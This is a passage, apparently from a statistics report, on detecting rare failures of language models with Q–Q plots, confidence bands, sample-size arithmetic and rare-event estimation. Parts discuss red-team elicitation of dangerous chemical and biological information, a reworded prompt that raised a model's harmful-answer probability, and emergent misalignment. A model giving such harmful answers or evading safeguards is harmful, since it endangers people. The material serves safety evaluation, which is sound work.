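Researchers who compare generated text with training data usually study features such as length or word frequency. In these studies, "tail" generally means rare words or sentences, which may be of good quality, so the results are only indirect evidence about the tails of the quality distribution.

Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, trained several models on English Wikipedia and compared a million generated texts with a million Wikipedia texts the models had not seen. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two cumulative distribution functions. For the length of texts from a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the distance was 0.031 when the model chose words at random according to their probabilities. It rose to 0.481 with beam sampling, which keeps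 only the most probable of several candidate texts at each step. Generation settings can therefore greatly change the distribution of a model's output, so a team should test the settings that users will receive.

This distance is no better at finding rare failures. The central example produces a distance of about 0.01, which is similar to the closest matches that Meister and Cotterell found between models and human text. The distance also stays the same if the failures become more severe.

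LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) later tested rare sentences more directly in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a model on 1.5 million English sentences and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could calculate each sentence's probability. They then trained other models on a million sentences from that output and compared these models' probability estimates with the true values for 500,000 new sentences.

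The new models assigned too little probability to these sentences, and the error was larger for rarer ones. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off. The researchers randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced words to find where the missing probability had gone, and found that the models gave the resulting malformed sentences too much probability. If a rater scored text from such a model, the malformed sentences would probably fall in the lower tail, while the sentences the model underproduced would be rare but well formed.

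The paper's plots of estimated against true probability resemble Q–Q plots, with a diagonal for perfect agreement, but each point gives two probabilities for the same sentence, whereas a Q–Q plot pairs values by rank. The experiment also shows why the reference must exclude training texts. After enough passes through the data, the model's estimates were almost perfect for sentences it had trained on but still too low for new ones.

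Those models were small by current standards, but recent work on other kinds of model has found similar patterns. *GRAFT* (2026) examined ELF, a family of diffusion models that generate text without choosing one word at a time. In 1,000 samples from each model, common words appeared about as often as in unseen human text from the same source, but rare words appeared too seldom and non-words were about twice as common. A standard automatic measure of fluency could give a better score to the faulty text, because the GPT-2 model behind it assigns low probability to rare words. Translation was largely unaffected, since the model could copy rare words from the original.

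*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) found a comparable gap in models that generate graphs (networks of points and links). Missing mass, a measure of how much of the training distribution the generated graphs leave out, was between 0.132 and 0.220 for rare patterns and at most 0.008 for other patterns.

The rules for choosing words can cause part of the gap. Many systems consider only the most probable next words, and *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that people sometimes choose words that these rules exclude. But Meister and Cotterell found that nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of words that together reach a chosen probability, often brought generated text closer to human text. Such a rule may shorten the lower tail of quality scores by preventing garbled text, and may also remove some unusual but good writing.

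A team that wanted to use training data as a quality reference would need the same raters to score unseen texts from the same source. That reference would be an extreme case of pooling, because a web corpus combines the work of millions of writers, from experts to spammers. A model could have a much shorter lower tail than its training data and still fail more often than any competent writer.

### A direct comparison in weather forecasting

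Weather researchers use two-sample Q–Q plots to compare a model's output with a reference of this kind. Google DeepMind trained its forecasting model GraphCast on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. *Quantile-Quantile (Q-Q) Plots for Comparing Forecasts and Observations*, a tutorial for the software package scores, plots GraphCast's two-day forecasts of daily rainfall against ERA5 for about a month in the winter of 2019–2020. It also plots forecasts from IFS, the European weather centre's physics-based system. The plot covers only the quantiles from 0.9 upwards because the interesting failures are in the upper tail.

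IFS stays fairly close to the diagonal, while GraphCast falls further below it. GraphCast therefore predicts extreme rainfall less often than it occurs in ERA5. An average over all places and days could easily hide this, because most of them have ordinary weather.

The tutorial's second version colours each point by its quantile level, which a two-sample plot normally does not show. The same colouring would let a reader find the 1st percentile on a plot of quality scores.

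The tutorial also warns that the highest quantiles are very uncertain. It suggests adding confidence bands by resampling blocks of data, because neighbouring places and days have similar weather.

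## How rare a failure the plot can show

The leftmost points of a Q–Q plot contain most of the evidence about rare failures, but they also vary the most by chance. A team needs to know how far these points can stray when nothing is wrong, and how rare a failure can be before a sample will probably miss it.

### Why the end points wander

Take n independent scores from a continuous distribution F and replace each score with the share of the distribution at or below it. Whatever the shape of F, these shares follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The i-th lowest share is below u exactly when at least i of the n shares are below u, which is a binomial probability. Working this out for every u gives the distribution that statisticians call Beta(i, n − i + 1). Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, give its mean and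 variance:

mean = i/(n + 1), variance = i(n − i + 1) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))

With 1,000 scores, the share at the median has a standard deviation of 0.016 and the lowest share has one of 0.001. Measured in shares, the lowest point is therefore the steadier of the two. But the plot shows scores, and Oldford approximates the error in a score by multiplying the error in the share by the slope of the quantile function:

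error in score ≈ Q′(p) × error in share

For the standard normal distribution, the slope is 2.5 at the median and about 300 at the 0.001 quantile, so the error is about 0.04 at the median and 0.3 at the lowest point. This approximation is rough at the lowest point, where the distribution of the lowest share is strongly skewed, but the Beta distribution gives exact ranges. In 95% of samples of 1,000 normal scores, the lowest score is between −4.05 and −2.68, while the median is within 0.08 of zero. With a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, those ranges are 49.7 to 56.6 for the lowest score and 69.6 to 70.4 for the median.

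A heavier tail makes the slope steeper and the end point less stable. For the earlier t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 1,000 scores falls between −20.3 and −3.8 in 95% of samples. Two samples from the same model could therefore have very different worst outputs.

### Pointwise and simultaneous bands

A pointwise 95% band shows, for each rank separately, the range that contains the point in 95% of samples. With 1,000 points, an average of 50 fall outside the band even when the reference distribution is correct. These points tend to occur in runs, because neighbouring points are correlated. In one of Oldford's normal samples of 25 values, the lowest point is outside the 95% band. Oldford considers this little or no evidence against normality, because the plot involves 25 such comparisons.

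A simultaneous 95% band contains all the points together in 95% of samples. The best-known version comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which allows the same error in the share of scores at or below each value. For 1,000 scores, this allowance is about 0.043, which is needed in the middle of the distribution but is far too wide in the tail. The 42 lowest scores make up less than 4.3% of the sample, so the band has no lower limit for any of them.

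Equal-local-level bands, also called tail-sensitive bands, correct this by giving every point the same chance of falling outside. Weine, McPeek and Abney (2021), in *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands*, calculate them as follows:

1. Choose a trial value η for the chance that any one point falls outside its range. For each rank i, the limits are the η/2 and 1 − η/2 quantiles of Beta(i, n − i + 1).
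2. Calculate the probability that at least one of the n points falls outside its range.
3. Adjust η until this probability is 5%.
4. Use the quantile function of the reference distribution to convert the limits from shares to scores.

The value of η depends only on the sample size and the overall error rate. For 1,000 scores and an overall rate of 5%, a formula that Weine and colleagues present gives an η of about 0.001. Dividing 5% equally among 1,000 tests would give 0.00005, which is much stricter than necessary because neighbouring points are correlated.

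The next table compares the three bands for 1,000 scores and a standard normal reference.

| Point | Pointwise | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Equal local levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −4.05 to −2.68 | No lower limit, up to −1.72 | −4.88 to −2.43 |
| Tenth-lowest | −2.59 to −2.12 | No lower limit, up to −1.63 | −2.78 to −1.99 |
| Median | ±0.08 | ±0.11 | ±0.13 |

The equal-local-level band is slightly wider in the middle and much narrower in the tail. In the central example, where 1% of outputs centre on −6, the tenth-lowest score is typically about −4.5, which is far outside the band. A single output at −4.5 would stay inside, because the band is much wider at the lowest point than at the tenth-lowest.

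Moscovich and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very large normal samples, the test behind these bands is as sensitive as any to a small group of unusual values. Among n outputs, failures are easy to detect if they are deeper than about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, because they show up in the lowest score, or if they are more common than about 1/√n, because they shift the mean. For 1,000 outputs, these limits are 3.7 standard deviations and 3%. The failures in the central example are deep enough to show up in the plot but too rare to show up in the average.

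The theory also covers shallower failures. If their frequency is n^(−β), with β between 0.5 and 0.75, their depth must exceed √(2(β − 0.5) ln n) to be detectable. For a failure rate of 1% in 1,000 outputs, this formula gives a depth of only 1.5. That is far too optimistic for a sample of this size, since failures centred on −2 barely showed in the earlier calculations.

These bands assume a known reference distribution. Fitting a normal distribution to the scores being tested changes the error rate. In simulations by Weine and colleagues with 500 normal scores, a nominal 5% band gave a false alarm in 0.35% of samples when they fitted the distribution using the sample mean and standard deviation. The rate was 10.2% with the median and the median absolute deviation, and 4.4% with the median and a more efficient robust measure of spread. The last combination is the default in their R package,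 qqconf.

### When the human scores are a sample too

On a two-sample plot, both coordinates of each point have sampling error. As given earlier, the typical chance gap between two 1st percentiles is 0.17 with 1,000 texts on each side. It would be only 0.12 if the team knew the human distribution exactly, so a band that treats the human scores as fixed would be too narrow.

A team can draw a separate band around each sample's quantile curve, but each band needs a confidence level above 95% for both to be correct together 95% of the time. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (2022) uses √0.95, or 97.47%, for each. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) uses 97.5%, which does not require the two samples to be independent.

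Another option is a single band for the difference between the two quantile functions. *Asymptotic Distribution and Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Ratios of Quantile Functions* (2017) derives one, but it requires estimating how steep each quantile function is, which is least reliable in the far tail, where there are few scores.

Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, avoid this problem by ranking both samples together. If the two distributions are the same, the number of model outputs among the s lowest-ranked texts follows a hypergeometric distribution, as if the s texts were drawn at random from the combined pool. Säilynoja et al. use simulation to adjust the limits until both samples stay within the band 95% of the time when the distributions are the same.

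The method assumes nothing about the shape of the human distribution, which makes it somewhat less sensitive. In the central example, the ten lowest of the 2,000 texts would typically all be model outputs. If the distributions were the same, all ten would come from the same source in about one in 500 samples. This is strong evidence if the team had planned to look at the ten lowest texts, but a simultaneous band for samples of this size may not flag it, because the threshold for each point is nearer to one in 1,000. The ranks also don't reflect how bad the failures are. The one-sample band detected them easily only because it assumed that human scores are normal, which makes a score of −4.5 almost impossible.

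With equal samples and no failures from people, the model must fail at least six times for the difference to reach the 5% level in a two-sided test, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ is about 0.03. To have an 80% chance of producing at least six failures in 1,000 outputs, a model has to fail about 0.8% of the time.

All these calculations treat the texts as independent. If they come in clusters, the sample contains less information than its size suggests.

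### Picking the real plot from a line-up

A team can use the line-up method from the first section instead of drawing a band. Viewers try to pick out the real plot among simulated ones. Oldford's version has 20 plots, so a viewer who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real one, and a single viewer's correct choice is significant at the 5% level.

Loy and colleagues tested 24 samples from t distributions against normal distributions with matching spread. Based on viewers' choices, they rejected normality for 12 of the samples. The Shapiro–Wilk test rejected it for 8, and the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, rejected it for 5. The samples had only 20 to 75 values, too few to show much about failures as rare as one in a hundred. Viewers also missed most of the samples with 10 degrees of freedom, whose tails are only slightly heavier than normal.

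The reasons viewers gave suggest that looking for bad outputs at the left end can mislead. Viewers who mentioned outliers were more likely to have chosen the real plot, while those who said the left side looked different were less likely. Viewers cited the left side much more often than the right, although every distribution in the experiment was symmetric.

A decoy can also look unusual by chance. In one line-up of plots with the reference line subtracted, 18 of 21 viewers chose the same decoy. Adding viewers does not solve this problem if they all see the same decoys, so a team should generate new decoys for some viewers. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023), a study of line-ups for regression, says a main limitation is that the method depends on each viewer's perceptual ability. It still recommends that analysts look at a line-up before they see the real plot on its own.

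To compare a model with people, a team can make the decoys by shuffling the labels, as described earlier. Every decoy for the central example contains the same ten failures, divided randomly between the two groups. Only about one decoy in 500 has all ten in one group, so the real plot should be the most lopsided of the 20. Simulating the decoys from a normal distribution would make the real plot much easier to spot, but it would test for normality rather than for a difference from human work.

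### Failures missing from the sample

If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Failure rate | Average number in 1,000 outputs | Chance of none in 1,000 | Outputs for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
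| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.00004 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.368 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.905 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | About 3 million |

A plot of 1,000 outputs will usually look clean even if the model fails catastrophically once in 10,000 outputs. A band or line-up can't reveal these failures if none are in the sample.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate p when a team sees no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. With no failures in 1,000 outputs, the 95% upper limit is 0.3%. At that failure rate, a model that answers a million requests a day would fail on 3,000 of them.

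A single observed failure also gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. One failure in 10,000 outputs gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Ten failures in the same number of outputs give an interval from 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. The relative standard error is about 1/√k for k failures, so measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within 10% takes about 100 failures and a million outputs. Someone also has to check the outputs that a judge model flags. At that failure rate, a judge that wrongly flags one ordinary output in 1,000 produces about ten false alarms for every real failure.

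The human sample has the same limits and is usually smaller. Suppose a team has 100 human texts and wants to compare the 0.1th percentiles. The sample has only a 9.5% chance of containing any text from the lowest 0.1% of human work. In a standard normal distribution, the lowest of 100 scores has a 95% range from −3.48 to −1.80, or from about the 0.03th percentile to the 3.6th. Generating a million model outputs would not make the human estimate more precise.

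With a human sample of this size, a clear group of model failures may also not show that the model fails more often than people. If a model fails ten times in 1,000 outputs and people never fail in 100 texts, the difference could be due to chance. Even if both had the same failure rate, there would be a 38% chance that all ten failures came from the model, because it produced ten times as many texts. The human result alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The team could fit a normal distribution to the human scores and extend its line to the 0.1th percentile, but the comparison would then depend on an assumption about the unobserved part of the human tail.

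### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Several methods estimate the rates of failures that ordinary sampling would miss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers such failures with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. If a failure is a score at or below c, and its probability is p, then c is the p quantile of the model's scores, which gives one point on the model's quantile curve. Repeating the estimate for several values of c would extend that curve further into the tail, but the human curve would still end where the human sample does.

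In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) mainly forecast the largest elicitation probability among the prompts that a model will receive after release. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, so the bad tail is the upper one. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that the upper tail of these scores becomes approximately exponential. The score that one prompt in n exceeds then rises linearly with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n.

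Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, and if the straight line continues, it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore that one prompt in 10,000 has a probability of at least 0.046 and one in 100,000 has at least 0.13. Plotting ψ against log n is the same as drawing a Q–Q plot with exponential quantiles on the horizontal axis, so the forecast extends a Q–Q plot beyond its last point.

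Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The tail fit underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit, and underestimates give false reassurance.

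Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed response, which is quick to calculate but omits other wordings of the same harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which may not hold when people adapt their requests to get around a model's safeguards. The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the original number of prompts.

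The ten highest scores may also be too few to show the tail's true shape. In one pilot study, researchers found a tail estimate that disappeared in a larger sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to have forecastable worst cases, points out that a model can be dangerous even when the forecast is accurate.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to one particular prompt. They use importance sampling, which draws answers from a second model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. If the original model gives answer x with probability P(x) and the second model gives it with probability R(x), the estimate from k answers is

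(1/k) · Σ h(x) · P(x)/R(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 1,000 times as likely under the second model. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001 of a failure, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to see one such failure on average.

The estimate is correct on average if the second model can produce every answer that the original can. But if some harmful answers are rarer under the second model than under the original, most samples will miss them and a few will greatly overcount them. To make the second model, Angell and colleagues steer the original towards unsafe answers by adding a vector to its internal activations. They also mix the steered model's word probabilities with the original's and can switch back to the original partway through an answer.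 They choose the settings that should give the least variable estimates.

They first asked five small open-weight models 313 harmful questions. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. After 10,000 random answers per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%. The figure for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. One answer per prompt is therefore weak evidence about the tail of answers a model could give.

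Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison left out prompts for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answers, so it mainly tested rates above about one in 10,000. Some published estimates are far lower. One request had an estimated 5 × 10⁻¹² probability of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, and a harmless-looking rewording raised it to 0.0015. Ordinary sampling can check the higher estimate but not the lower one.

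The researchers also used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded prompts to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The prompts were 25 versions of each of 309 requests. If the researchers split the individual prompts at random, nearly every request had versions in both groups, making the test easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and its accuracy depends on the judge that decides which answers are harmful. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a second one. They repeatedly give more of the sampling budget to partly written answers whose internal representations suggest that a failure is likely.

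Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), instead blend a model with a less safe version of itself in different proportions. They measure the failure rate in the blends where it is high and extend the trend to the original model. To sort prompts into those that produced a failure in 100,000 attempts and those that did not, they needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. Sorting prompts this way is easier than estimating each rate accurately. Their method also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling used the less safe model without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues make to reduce the error.

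Failures can also depend mainly on the input. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes school mathematics problems whose numbers can be changed, where a small set of inputs causes most of the errors. The researchers learn which inputs these are, sample them more often and correct the estimate for this. They report relative standard errors of about 1% for error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Ordinary sampling would need between 10 million and 100 million answers for the same precision.

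### Reaching the tail in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, which estimates the probability that a model's reply exceeds a chosen severity when the prompt comes from a specified random distribution. It needs only the model's replies, not its weights. The study measures severity by the reply's length or amount of repetition, so the bad tail is again the upper one.

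RARETRAP splits a small probability into a product of larger ones. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe replies. It then makes small random changes to these prompts to produce 900 new ones, rejecting any change that takes the severity below the level of the first 100. The most severe tenth of this new set determines the next level, and the process repeats until it reaches the target. Each completed step contributes a factor of 0.1, and the last factor is the share of the final set that meets the target.

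For Qwen3-14B, one run passed through repetition scores of 0.382, 0.566 and 0.646 before reaching the target of 0.99. Each of these three intermediate scores contributed a factor of 0.1, and about 41% of the final set met the target, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.41, or 4.1 in 10,000. The run used 3,700 replies. Ordinary sampling of that many replies would have found only one or two failures on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the estimated probability of a reply of at least 6,000 tokens (word pieces) was 2.3 in 10,000. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 1.3%.

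The prompts are random strings of about 40 tokens, built from the vocabulary of another model or of the tested model itself, so these numbers do not show how often users would see such replies. Changing the vocabulary reduced gpt-oss-20b's estimated probability of an overlong reply from 30.5% to 1.8%. A claim about rare failures in ordinary use would require prompts like those users write.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with ordinary sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed within sampling error. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. They also warn that tied severity scores can bias the estimates, which would be a serious problem with five-point quality ratings.

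RARETRAP works best when failures develop gradually, so that a moderately bad reply leads to a worse one. In the central example, the failures form a separate group with almost nothing between them and the ordinary outputs. If the first 1,000 prompts produced no failures, RARETRAP would keep the worst ordinary outputs and search near them, but the prompts that cause failures might be elsewhere.

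## Where generated text breaks the i.i.d. assumption

The bands and sample sizes in the previous section assume that scores are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Scores are independent if knowing one gives no information about the others, and identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution. Either condition can fail while the other holds. If a team draws prompts at random and generates ten outputs for each, every score has the same overall distribution, but scores for outputs that share a prompt are dependent. If the team generates one output for each prompt on a fixed list, the scores may be independent, but those for hard and easy prompts have different distributions.

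### Where dependence comes from

A language model generates a text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so one error can lead to many more. Suppose texts are 1,000 words long and 1% of all words are faulty. If the faults were independent, the average text would have ten, and fewer than two texts in 100,000 would have more than 25. But if the faults all come from the 2% of texts that fall into a repetition loop halfway through, those texts have 500 faults each and the rest have none. The average is still ten per text, but the looping texts would form a separate group at the left end of a Q–Q plot.

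If each point on the plot stands for a whole text, dependence within a text doesn't break the i.i.d. assumption. If a team plots a score for every sentence instead, one text that gets stuck repeating itself can produce dozens of low points. The turns of a conversation have the same problem, since each reply depends on the earlier ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to experts who try to provoke harmful answers and adapt each attempt to the last reply. A hundred such attempts count as one trial. A second trial has to start with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

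Repeated outputs for one prompt are independent given that prompt, provided the system generates each one in a fresh session with the same settings. If we already know the prompt, learning that the first output scored 40 does not help us predict the second. In a pool of many prompts, the same score of 40 suggests that its prompt was hard, so the other outputs for that prompt are probably low too. We can write each score as X = A + E, where A is the average for the prompt and E is the deviation of one output from it. Two outputs for the same prompt share A and have independent deviations, so their correlation is

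ρ = Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(E))

The intraclass correlation is 0 if all prompts have the same average score and 1 if all outputs for the same prompt get the same score.

Prompts can also depend on one another. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of advice on maintaining industrial machines, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, results on questions from the same rule had an average correlation of about 0.9.

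Some clusters of prompts are less obvious. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) converted prompts from eight benchmarks into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They calculated the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. It was between 0.61 and 0.90 for all 15 sets of prompts. This is weak evidence by itself, because almost any collection of real sentences would probably look clustered compared with uniformly scattered points. For four sets of attack prompts, they also estimated that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. These factors are too high if prompts within a cluster still differ in difficulty, because they counted each cluster as one sample.

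Repeated scoring by a judge can add further dependence. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, with ten ratings per answer. On a set with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ratings of the same answer had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If a team scores 100 outputs ten times each and plots all 1,000 scores, its sample is still only 100 outputs.

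Using several judges helps less if they come from the same provider, because models from one provider often share training data and methods. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how rewording an instruction changed the verdicts of 25 judges from six providers. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but two of the paper's four claims no longer held when the judges were grouped by provider. If one judge scores a whole sample under one instruction, a shift caused by the wording affects every point, and generating more outputs will not average it out.

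### The design effect

Suppose a team has k prompts with m outputs each, for a total of n = km, and each score has variance σ². The sum of the scores for one prompt has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the second part comes from the correlated pairs. Adding up the k prompts and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall mean:

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would estimate the mean equally well.

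With k = 100 prompts, m = 10 outputs per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 outputs are then equivalent to about 182 independent ones, and the standard error of the mean is 2.3 times as large as the usual formula gives. Adding more outputs for the same prompts hardly helps, because the effective sample size stays below k/ρ = 200 however large m is. One output for each of 1,000 unrelated prompts would give an effective sample size of 1,000.

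Losses of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 outputs for each prompt. The correlation between outputs for the same prompt was only 0.258, but the design effect was 5.90, which reduced 2,400 outputs to an effective sample size of 407. For *DiagnosticIQ*, the design effect was about 40 and the effective sample size was about 130.

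*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended a similar correction when most published test results had no error bars. Clustered standard errors start from the usual variance of the mean and add, for every pair of scores in the same cluster, the product of their deviations from the mean divided by n². On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

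The pooled points of a Q–Q plot still estimate the overall distribution when outputs are correlated, because the expected share of outputs at or below any score c is the average of that share over the prompts, with or without correlation. However, the points vary more between samples than an ordinary confidence band allows. If the prompt averages and the deviations from them are both normal, the 95% range for the median in the example is about ±0.16 standard deviations, twice the ±0.08 for 1,000 independent scores.

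Pooling also requires the same number of outputs per prompt, or weights that correct for unequal numbers. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied how training a model on bad advice in one field leads to harmful answers in others. Eight of the 83 test questions had 50 outputs each and the other 75 had four each, so those eight supplied 400 of the 700 outputs. In one experiment, the rate of harmful answers was 45.4% when questions were weighted equally and 50.4% when outputs were.

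When cluster sizes differ, the design effect for a plain average of the outputs should set m to the size of the cluster that a typical output belongs to. In Nadaf's sample this is 30.3, which would give a design effect of 15.6 if the correlation were 0.5. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes the average cluster size as a reasonable substitute for m, but that average is 8.4 outputs per question in this sample and would give a design effect of only 4.7 at the same correlation.

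### When ten failures are one finding

The figure of 182 applies to the mean. At a point in the tail, the corresponding figure depends on whether outputs for the same prompt tend to fail together. The calculation replaces each score with 1 if it is at or below a cutoff and 0 otherwise, then uses the correlation between these values in the formula. The next table gives the results for 100 prompts with ten outputs each. The first three rows assume normal prompt averages and normal deviations, with ρ = 0.5 for the scores.

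| Quantity | Correlation within a prompt | Design effect | Effective outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.50 | 5.5 | 182 |
| Share below the median | 0.33 | 4.0 | 250 |
| Share below the 1st percentile | 0.12 | 2.1 | 480 |
| Share of failures, if 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do | 1.00 | 10 | 100 |

In the normal case, an output usually needs both a hard prompt and bad luck to fall below the 1st percentile. When one output falls below it, another output for the same prompt has only a 13% chance of doing the same. Clustering therefore reduces the effective sample size less for the tail than for the mean. If failures instead come from a few prompts that always fail, clustering reduces it more for the tail, to at most 100, the number of prompts.

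If 1% of outputs fail overall, a sample of 1,000 independent outputs would almost certainly include a failure. But if the failures all come from 1% of prompts, a sample of 100 prompts misses them 37% of the time, and the Q–Q plot won't show them.

When the sample includes one such prompt, the plot shows ten points far below the line, just as it would for ten failures on ten different prompts. Treating the outputs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.48% to 1.83% for the failure rate. Treating the result as one failing prompt in 100 gives 0.03% to 5.4%. The ten points are strong evidence that this prompt causes failures, but they give little information about how many other prompts do. Colouring the points by prompt would distinguish the two cases.

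Most cases lie between these extremes. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in formulas for rare events gives only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure probability. With an average failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.5 between failures, this model gives a 5.3% chance of seeing no failures in 100 prompts with ten outputs each. The ordinary formula with an effective sample size of 182 gives 16%.

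Failure rates can vary widely between prompts. In one of Nadaf's trained models, the share of harmful answers ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. Nadaf therefore treats the question as the unit of analysis. One version of the model gave 670 answers to 52 questions, and 26.9% of the answers were harmful. The 95% interval is 16.7% to 40.2% when based on 52 observations, but 23.7% to 30.4% when all 670 answers are treated as independent.

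Another version had a rate of 41.0%, with an interval of 28.7% to 54.6%. The two intervals overlap heavily, so Nadaf draws no conclusion from the difference in rates. Intervals based on 670 outputs would not have overlapped. Counting each question once is cautious, because repeated outputs add some information unless they all agree. Nadaf did this because a more exact calculation needed the separate judgements, which were no longer available.

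Published results often leave out the numbers needed for such a calculation. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.22%.

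### A heavy tail made from normal scores

Suppose a model answers two kinds of prompt equally often. Its scores are normal with a mean of 0 on both, but their variance is 0.25 on the first kind and 1.75 on the second. The pooled variance is the average of the two, which is 1. The fourth power of a normal deviation averages three times the squared variance, so for the pool it averages

3 × (0.25² + 1.75²) / 2 = 4.69

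Subtracting 3 gives an excess kurtosis of about 1.69 for the pooled data, although the excess kurtosis is 0 for each kind of prompt. The pooled quantiles also show heavier tails than a normal distribution.

| Percentile | Standard normal | Pooled scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | −1.28 | −1.16 |
| 5th | −1.64 | −1.70 |
| 1st | −2.33 | −2.72 |
| 0.1th | −3.09 | −3.81 |

The pooled scores form the usual heavy-tailed curve on a normal Q–Q plot, while separate plots for the two kinds of prompt give straight lines with slopes of 0.50 and 1.32. More generally, pooling normal distributions with the same mean gives an excess kurtosis of 3 × Var(V)/(average of V)², where V is the variance for a randomly chosen prompt. This excess kurtosis is positive whenever the variances differ.

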